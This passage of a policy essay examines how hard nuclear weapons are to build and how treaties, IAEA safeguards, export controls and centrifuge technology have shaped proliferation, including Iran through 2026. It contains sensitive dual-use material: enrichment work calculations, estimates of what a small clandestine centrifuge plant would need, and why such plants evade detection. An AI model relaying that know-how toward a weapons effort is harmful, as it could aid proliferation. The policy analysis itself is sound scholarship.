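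That was enough for a chain reaction in rich ore if water soaked the ore and slowed the neutrons, and if the ore contained little else that absorbed them. The reaction stopped when its heat turned the water to steam, and started again when water seeped back in. Davis and colleagues report evidence that one reactor ran for half an hour at a time, with breaks of two and a half hours. The reactors they describe lasted 100,000 to 300,000 years. They didn't explode, because they ran on slowed neutrons.

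If people had evolved two billion years earlier, they would have had this richer uranium to start from. The last section's example, 25 kg at 90% with 0.3% left in the waste, would then have needed much less natural uranium:

F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.037 − 0.003) ≈ 660 kg

That leaves about 635 kg of waste. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 3.018 for uranium at 3.7%, so the separative work is:

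SWU = 25 × 1.758 + 635 × 5.771 − 660 × 3.018 ≈ 44 + 3,665 − 1,992 ≈ 1,700

| | Today's uranium | Uranium at the time of Oklo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 | 0.711% | 3.7% |
| Natural uranium needed | 5,456 kg | 660 kg |
| Separative work | about 4,800 SWU | about 1,700 SWU |
| Gaseous diffusion steps, with perfect barriers | nearly 1,700 | nearly 1,300 |

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the energy and capital needed for enrichment are proportional to separative work, so enrichment would have cost nearly two-thirds less. Builders would still have needed nearly 1,300 diffusion steps, because the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 still had to rise more than 230-fold. If Oak Ridge's whole bill had fallen in proportion to the separative work, the Manhattan Project would still have cost over $1.1 billion at the time, instead of $1.89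 billion. That saving would have mattered to a middle-sized country, but it would have left a terrorist cell about as far from a bomb as it is now.

Even uranium from the birth of the solar system, at 17% uranium-235, would have needed about 530 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment. The physicist John Holdren (2026) writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a uranium explosive becomes theoretically possible at about 20%, but would hardly be practical at that level.

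Richer natural uranium would also have changed the politics. Most modern reactors could have run on it without enrichment, so more countries could have had reactors without outside help, and reactors make plutonium. But no government could have claimed to be enriching uranium for its power stations, so an enrichment plant would have looked much more like a weapons programme. It's hard to say which effect would have been larger.

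### How much does one lucky case show?

Bostrom seems right that the world avoided easily built nuclear weapons through luck rather than good judgement. The scientists who discovered fission didn't know beforehand how hard a bomb would be to build, and once the US government took the possibility seriously, it built one as fast as it could. If a bomb had required only simple materials such as glass and a battery, the same research would presumably have revealed that.

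No general law makes great destruction expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity. Nuclear weapons were expensive because of the steps needed to make fissile material, and the next dangerous technology may not require such expensive steps.

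Expertise isn't a reliable guide either. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but his expertise was in chemical explosives.

The implications of the nuclear case for future inventions are much less clear. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (harmful or mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from almost no information, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next ball is black after n draws without one. If nuclear weapons are the only relevant draw, that is one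 in three. If a hundred major inventions count, it is about 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as a draw, so we can't infer much from the record.

Survivors also have to be careful about treating their survival as evidence, since a black ball that killed everyone would leave nobody to observe it. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's hypothesis because his threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the population, and most people would survive devastation at that level and remember it. No invention has yet done this to the civilisation that made it, which is some evidence that black balls aren't common.

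Nielsen gives a better reason to distrust the record. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them. This weakens the argument people sometimes make that a substance like ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches, can't be easy to make because it would have formed by chance by now. Someone who understood water very well would direct their search rather than try arrangements at random. New weapons usually come from directed search, so a long history without accidents doesn't show that there is nothing to find.

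Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole landscape alight with a spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen calls a technology like this a "recipe for ruin" because it is simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. He hasn't done the detailed calculations for his planet. Even if they supported the idea, they would show only that physics allows such worlds, not that Earth is one.

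The best reply to Nielsen is that understanding also helps people find defences. A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the paper, suggests that a beneficial technology can make those not yet invented less dangerous. A century of medical progress, for example, has made a human-caused pandemic less dangerous than it would have been. Nielsen accepts something similar, noting that fire is much easier to deal with in a society with firefighters and fire-resistant materials. But this helps only where a defence exists, and after eighty years there is still no good way to protect a city from a nuclear explosion. Nielsen treats the vulnerable world and its rough opposite, a "friendly world" in which ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, as two ends of a continuum, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

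### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, he writes that many people in technology think small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but that he has never seen a data series showing it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon offer about the same lethality per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

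This is a good objection to anyone who claims that such a trend already exists, though Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't. It's a weaker objection to the hypothesis, which concerns a discovery that could break with past trends. A graph of the largest bombs dropped before August 1945 wouldn't have predicted Hiroshima. Sandberg also points out that the heavier weapons need big support teams. That need is an industrial barrier, so the flat trend may only show that such barriers have held so far.

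Hanson's other objections are about policy. He worries that extreme scenarios will make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, someone can imagine another that more government would cause. He also complains that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new dangers.

This has some merit, given that Bostrom argues a general defence against black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person per year this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He mentions the risk of despotism and of a world government that fails with nothing to replace it, but admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides.

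In Bostrom's defence, his conclusion is conditional. He says that the case for mass surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he doesn't judge whether it outweighs the dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critical essay, points out that critics often misread him as claiming that mass surveillance is necessary whatever happens. But since nobody knows how probable the hypothesis is, his conclusion gives governments little guidance. The narrower measures he lists, such as vetting staff in certain laboratories or leaving DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies, are easier to defend because they would do far less harm if he is wrong.

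### Would institutions have adapted in time?

An optimist could say that if nuclear weapons had been easy to build, people would have coped because they would have had to. A commenter in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper argues that regulation and law enforcement have already adjusted to weapons of mass destruction.

Bostrom doubts that the world would adapt quickly enough. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and eliminating most of the weapons would have reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament. A worse danger might create more political will, but governments take years to negotiate an agreement, and a simple method for building a weapon could spread online within hours.

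*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some grounds for hope. Large organisations have more resources, so they generally get new capabilities before small groups do, and people who want to cause mass harm tend to be in small groups because most people don't want to join them. Governments and companies therefore usually have time to prepare, and how much depends on how hard the technology is to build. If nuclear weapons had been easy to build, terrorists would have had them almost as soon as the first government did.

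The difficulty of building nuclear weapons has slowed their spread for more than eighty years, and governments needed much of that time to agree on controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then five states had tested a bomb. If 25 kg of unenriched uranium had been enough to make one, many more states would probably have done so.

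## How much did treaties and export controls add?

Only a few more states have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, although many others could now afford them. The treaty may explain only part of this, because most countries have never seriously tried to build a bomb, and some that did gave up for reasons that had little to do with inspectors or export licences.

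### The bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five members that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

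A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may build a declared enrichment plant for peaceful purposes, even though enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. A member may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. On paper, a state could therefore build nearly everything it needs for a bomb while inside the treaty, then leave before making one.

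The founders of this system knew it was imperfect. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that several of them thought they couldn't stop nuclear weapons from spreading. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it opened in 1957. He wanted it to share civil technology and prevent proliferation, but also to make nuclear technology look legitimate and draw public attention away from its military side. In Röhrlich's account, states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

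Röhrlich adds that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay.

### Counting material

Safeguards resemble a bank audit. For each plant that handles loose nuclear material, inspectors work out how much is missing from the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

A gap between the amount of plutonium a plant should have and the amount it measures may come from measurement error rather than loss or theft. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Power stations are much easier to check because inspectors can count their sealed fuel assemblies.

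Seals and cameras make up for some of the measurement error. If the seal on a container is intact, nobody has to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, a treaty member, passed these checks throughout the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, partly at the site the inspectors visited. The inspectors learned how big the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

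The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of certain equipment, and must let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 states have it in force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

Under the protocol, inspectors can also take samples in places where a state says it has no nuclear material. Natural uranium has almost the same share of uranium-235 everywhere, so a few specks with a different share are good evidence that someone has enriched uranium. In 2003 inspectors in Iran found highly enriched particles, most of which seem to have arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

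Safeguards rely on the physical barrier. They work because every way of building a bomb depends on a few substances that inspectors can weigh and trace.

### Listing equipment

The treaty also bars members from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. It doesn't name the equipment, so in 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published the list in 1974. Officials call it a "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

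In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it described the explosion as peaceful. The main nuclear suppliers, including France, which was then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers that accepted safeguards.

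After the discoveries in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list, covering dual-use goods that ordinary industry also buys. Its members also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, it decides by consensus, and each government issues its own licences. In 2008, after the United States lobbied for it, the group exempted India from the safeguards requirement, although India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

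Export control lists also need a bottleneck, such as a part that few people buy. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry wants the main parts of an enrichment plant, so an order for them stands out. The dual-use list is much harder to enforce, because thousands of factories buy the same machine tools and metals for legitimate work. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has argued that determined states can build simple centrifuges without importing the restricted parts.

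### Guarantees, threats and force

Much of what governments did to prevent proliferation happened outside nonproliferation treaties. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, if necessary with nuclear weapons. That promise is probably a large part of why West Germany and Japan didn't build a bomb, though they had the industry to do so.

The United States also threatened countries, including some of those allies. Under laws that Congress passed in 1976 and 1977, a country that imports enrichment or reprocessing technology without meeting certain conditions can lose American economic and military aid. Presidents can waive the penalty, and did for Pakistan in the 1980s, when they wanted its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

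Some governments used force. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Such attacks depend on the industrial barrier as much as inspections do, because a reactor or an enrichment plant is large and hard to move.

It is not clear how well military strikes on reactors work. Syria never rebuilt its reactor after it was bombed. In Iraq, however, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack on the Osirak reactor turned a hesitant nuclear weapons effort into a determined and secret one. Defeat in the Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme.

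### Forecasts and outcomes

In a televised debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. As president in March 1963, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

| Year | Kennedy's forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
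| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6, or 7 counting India |
| 2026 | none | 9 |

The gap between these columns overstates what non-proliferation policy achieved, though people often use it as a measure. Kennedy's 1963 forecast came with the condition "unless we are successful", and he had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time. Forecasters in this period also tended to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one.

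Kennedy's 1960 forecast was about capacity, and it was early but not absurdly wrong. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. If the true figure is anywhere near that, difficulty alone can't explain why only nine countries have them.

### Countries that stopped

Researchers disagree about how many states have tried to build nuclear weapons, because it is hard to say when interest becomes a programme. Philipp Bleek's chronology *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists about thirty that at least explored the idea. Only ten built a weapon, and South Africa later gave its weapons up.

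| Country | How far it got | Main reasons it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Research and plans for producing plutonium, from the 1940s to the 1960s | Cost, domestic opposition, and the hope of American help in a war |
| South Korea | A secret programme in the 1970s, with plans to buy a French reprocessing plant | American threats to the alliance |
| Taiwan | A research reactor and secret work on plutonium, from the 1960s to the 1980s | American pressure, in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
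| South Africa | Six finished bombs by 1989 | Fewer military threats, a wish to end its isolation, and the coming end of white rule |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads inherited from the Soviet Union, which Russia could launch and Ukraine could not | Security assurances, compensation, and pressure from the United States and Russia |

South Korea is probably the best evidence that policy mattered. President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971. American officials discouraged France from selling South Korea a reprocessing plant and told Park that he was endangering the whole relationship with Washington. He gave up the plant in early 1976. Supply-side control delayed him, but the threat to the relationship worked because he needed American protection more than a bomb.

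Taiwan's case was similar. Its research reactor was the same general type as the Canadian one India had used. In early 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and the American government then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. A country with fewer ties to the United States could have refused.

Sweden decided against nuclear weapons mostly for domestic reasons. Officers worried that the weapons would take money from the rest of the armed forces, and the public turned against the idea. American supply policy may also have helped. The United States offered cheap enriched fuel for power reactors on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, which made Sweden's own natural-uranium reactors less attractive. Those reactors could also have produced plutonium for bombs.

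Export controls didn't stop South Africa. It mined its own uranium, built its own enrichment plant, and made its bombs while under heavy sanctions. It dismantled them when its leaders no longer saw much use for them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and revealed in 1993 that it had built them. The IAEA could then check the history of the whole weapons programme only because South Africa's new policy was to let inspectors see nearly everything.

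Ukraine never fully controlled its warheads, so it didn't exactly give up a working arsenal. But in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, and again on a much larger scale in 2022. Any government asked to trade weapons for assurances now has a discouraging example.

### What the statistics can show

Researchers can choose case studies that suit their argument, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of countries. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way studied 154 countries between 1945 and 2000. They recorded when any of them first seriously explored nuclear weapons, launched a programme or acquired a bomb. They then estimated how various conditions changed a country's chance of taking each step in a given year.

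Countries with more industrial capacity or a long-standing military rival were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, while those with a great-power ally were less likely to. Rising income increased the likelihood in poor countries but not in rich ones, which suggests that as countries develop, their ability to build a bomb at first grows faster than their reasons not to.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke studied the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used seven resources, including uranium deposits, electricity supply and several kinds of specialist, to measure each country's ability to make a bomb. Treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but the treaty's existence had not clearly reduced proliferation worldwide.

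One would expect that result if the treaty mainly attracted countries that didn't want the bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using other treaties to estimate how willing each country was to sign them. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar non-members. This is better evidence that the treaty helped, though a general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to whether a government secretly wants a bomb.

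Sanctions are more effective than they look. Nicholas Miller points out in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that governments that depend on the United States know a weapons programme would bring sanctions, so they tend not to start one. The countries that end up under sanctions, such as North Korea, are those that had already decided to accept them. The threat of sanctions may therefore usually work even if sanctions fail once imposed.

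None of these estimates is very secure, because only ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Mark Bell tested the usual explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that few held up when he varied the statistical model, and that they were poor at predicting cases the models hadn't seen. The case histories, which are probably more convincing, suggest that American pressure kept South Korea and Taiwan from getting the bomb, and that alliances kept a few more countries from trying. It is harder to say whether the treaty achieved much on its own, but it gave the pressure a legal basis, and inspections let allies reassure each other.

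### Four that got through

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke no promise under it. All three got a lot of foreign help. France built Israel's reactor at Dimona and helped with the plant that extracts its plutonium. Canada and the United States supplied India. Pakistan started its enrichment work with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. The French and Canadian help mostly came before suppliers had agreed on any common rules, so stricter export controls might have slowed the Israeli and Indian programmes considerably.

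North Korea is the more worrying failure because it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Safeguards worked as intended when the inspectors analysed samples of its plutonium and found that it had probably separated more than it had declared.

Other governments then had to act on the inspectors' warning. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years' warning before the test, but neither sanctions nor negotiation stopped the programme. The risk to Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, made a military attack very unattractive.

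### Iran since June 2025

Iran is still a treaty member and says it doesn't want nuclear weapons, but it has enriched uranium far beyond what its one working power station needs. In 2015 it agreed with six major powers to enrich to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stock of enriched uranium and accept unusually close monitoring. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

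On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). American estimates of how long the strikes delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

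Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran later allowed some visits to undamaged sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that has not ended. The targets included nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In mid-November, Nakhoul and Irish (2026) reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that the US and Iranian governments each believed time was on their side, and that former negotiators thought fighting could resume before diplomacy resolved the stalemate.

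The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all inspections in Iran in February because of the war and had just resumed them at one site, the Bushehr power station. Murphy reports that Bushehr was still the only site the agency had inspected in the quarter before the November board meeting.

The main worry is Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors last verified in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, the highest level Iran had declared, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. By the formula in the earlier worked example, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 97% of the separative work needed to reach 90%. Iran would therefore need much less enrichment capacity to go from 60% to 90% than it needed to reach 60%.

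That is why one uninspected plant at Isfahan matters so much. In a confidential report that Reuters saw in November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex there. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most enriched uranium was probably in the same complex. Nobody outside Iran has shown that the plant works, or even that Iran finished building it.

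### Inspection without access

When Iran denies inspectors access, the IAEA can still report the refusal, and it has done so repeatedly. These reports are useful because other governments then know that they can't rely on Iran's declarations. But it is hard to tell from outside why Iran is refusing access. It may be hiding work on a weapon, keeping its uranium to bargain with, or protecting it from another attack.

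Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away. They also complained that Iran ignores a rule requiring it to share the designs of new facilities early, under which inspectors would have learned about Isfahan long before June 2025.

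In the accounting equation, the opening stock is now 440 kg and the closing stock is unknown. Even if Iran let inspectors back tomorrow, they would have to find the material and measure it again to restore continuity of knowledge. If they found only 380 kg, it might take years to establish whether the other 60 kg was under rubble or in a hidden store.

The strikes raised Iran's industrial barrier by destroying plants that had taken decades to build, but they also ended most of the inspections that would show whether Iran was rebuilding them. Whether the gain outweighed the loss depends on how much enrichment capacity survived, and the inspectors can't find that out.

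Iran also shows a limit of the physical barrier. Making highly enriched uranium takes a big plant, which satellites can see and aircraft can hit, but a few hundred kilograms of the finished material fits in containers that a truck can carry. Governments therefore have their best chance of controlling fissile material during production.

Enforcement has stalled too. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). After the 2006 report, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China voted against the report. Both can veto council resolutions, so the Arms Control Association thinks action is unlikely.

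### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet roughly every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence in the draft saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward and called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

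The deadlock at the 11th NPT Review Conference may not have weakened the treaty much. Members' obligations don't depend on a final document, and the Arms Control Association reports that members still expressed general support for the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and argues that such meetings shouldn't focus on regional issues.

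Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would do more damage. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that lawmakers had submitted a bill in September 2026 to leave the treaty. If Iran left, the safeguards agreement it is accused of breaking would also lapse, and inspectors would lose their legal right to see the uranium. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly develop a bomb if Iran did.

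## Has cheaper technology already lowered the nuclear barrier?

A country that set out to build a bomb today would find enrichment much easier than the Manhattan Project did. The main reason is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that heavier molecules collect near the wall and lighter ones nearer the middle.

American scientists tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges during the Second World War but couldn't make the machines reliable. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, credit much of the later progress to Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war who worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. Programmes in the United States and Europe built on that work. Wellerstein, in *Zippe's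 Centrifuges* (2012), attributes the technology's later spread partly to the period's enthusiasm for sharing civil nuclear technology and to hopes of profit. Centrifuges now do all the world's commercial uranium enrichment.

### Fifty times less electricity

Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association, compared with 2,500 for gaseous diffusion. The 4,800 SWU in the earlier worked example would therefore take about 240,000 kilowatt-hours with centrifuges rather than 12 million with diffusion.

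| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for 4,800 SWU | 12 million kWh | 240,000 kWh |
| Average power, if the work takes a year | 1.4 megawatts | 27 kilowatts |
| Time Reed's household would need to use as much | nearly 1,700 years | 33 years |
| Power used per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts |

A country's first centrifuges would be less efficient than a modern commercial plant, so its bill would be higher, but still trivial for a government. The amount of separative work is the same, so the whole saving comes from a lower industrial barrier.

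The last row of the table matters most for detection. Wood and colleagues compare a centrifuge plant's heat output, 160 watts per square metre, to that of a building where people prepare food, and conclude that infrared cameras can't pick out the plant by its heat. The plant can also look like any other factory from outside. Very little gas escapes, so air samples are useful only within a few kilometres, and inspectors must already know roughly where the plant is.

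Declared plants are a problem too. A large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU of enrichment a year, 29 times the amount in the example. A country that enriches fuel for a single reactor therefore has enough capacity for dozens of bombs a year, and Wood and colleagues warn that it could switch to weapons material before other governments had time to respond. The country could also defend owning the plant as insurance against losing its foreign supplier, since nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more even if enriching at home cost three times the market price.

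Past cases suggest that secret enrichment plants are hard to find. Iran worked on centrifuges for more than 15 years before non-government sources exposed the programme in 2002. In 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. Two years later North Korea showed one to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges.

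### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp (2014) makes the fullest argument that the barrier has already fallen, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. Studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret supported this conclusion.

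According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat who reviewed the paper, gives a slightly different count, saying that thirteen of the twenty countries built their plants without outside help. Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same for half a century while ordinary industry has kept improving. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

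In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp also estimated that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. By comparison, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people.

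A newcomer would probably spend more than Kemp's $20 million. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, thinks that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state that had stolen some of the designs. Kemp's figure is for a plant, while Acton's includes learning how to build one. Neither includes the other costs of making a weapon. But most governments could afford even Acton's figure if they wanted a bomb badly enough.

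Kemp concludes from this that governments can't decide which countries get the bomb by regulating access to technology, and that they need to address the reasons countries want it. That means reducing the threat to countries that want the bomb out of fear, and making leaders who seek it for status look like villains rather than heroes. He would keep export controls, because they slow countries down, limit access to the best centrifuges and obstruct other routes to a bomb.

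The strongest evidence for Kemp's view is that the 1980s and 1990s brought no wave of new nuclear states, even though the technological barrier had fallen. Such a wave should have followed if technology had been the main thing holding countries back. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Kemp's interview suggests that most states are content to know they could build a bomb and value their economic and security ties more than having one.

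However, the countries that found centrifuges easy to build were mostly not the ones trying hardest to get a bomb. Libya and Iraq did want one, and both failed. Nearly any state may be able to build centrifuges, but Kemp's history is evidence of this only for the states that did. Applying the conclusion to poor and badly governed countries is an extrapolation, and those may be the countries that worry other governments most.

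American policy already seems to focus more on who owns centrifuges than on stopping their spread. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, call it contradictory that the Trump administration insists on no enrichment at all in Iran while apparently tolerating the spread of the same technology elsewhere. The policy is at least consistent with the view that a country's intentions matter more than its technology, but those intentions can change much faster than the country can dismantle an enrichment plant.

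### What the Khan network sold

New technology can also spread without doing its new owners much good. Alexander Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the spread of a technology into four stages:

- Diffusion: new users get access to it.
- Adoption: they put it into production or widespread use.
- Integration: they change their existing systems to make use of it.
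- Stabilisation: other countries act to contain or reverse the spread.

Most alarm about new technology concerns its spread. Montgomery, a political scientist, argues that the net effect is usually small because so much goes wrong at later stages and other governments react so strongly.

He tests this on the network run by A. Q. Khan, who sold Pakistan's centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If access to technology were enough, Khan's customers should have done very well.

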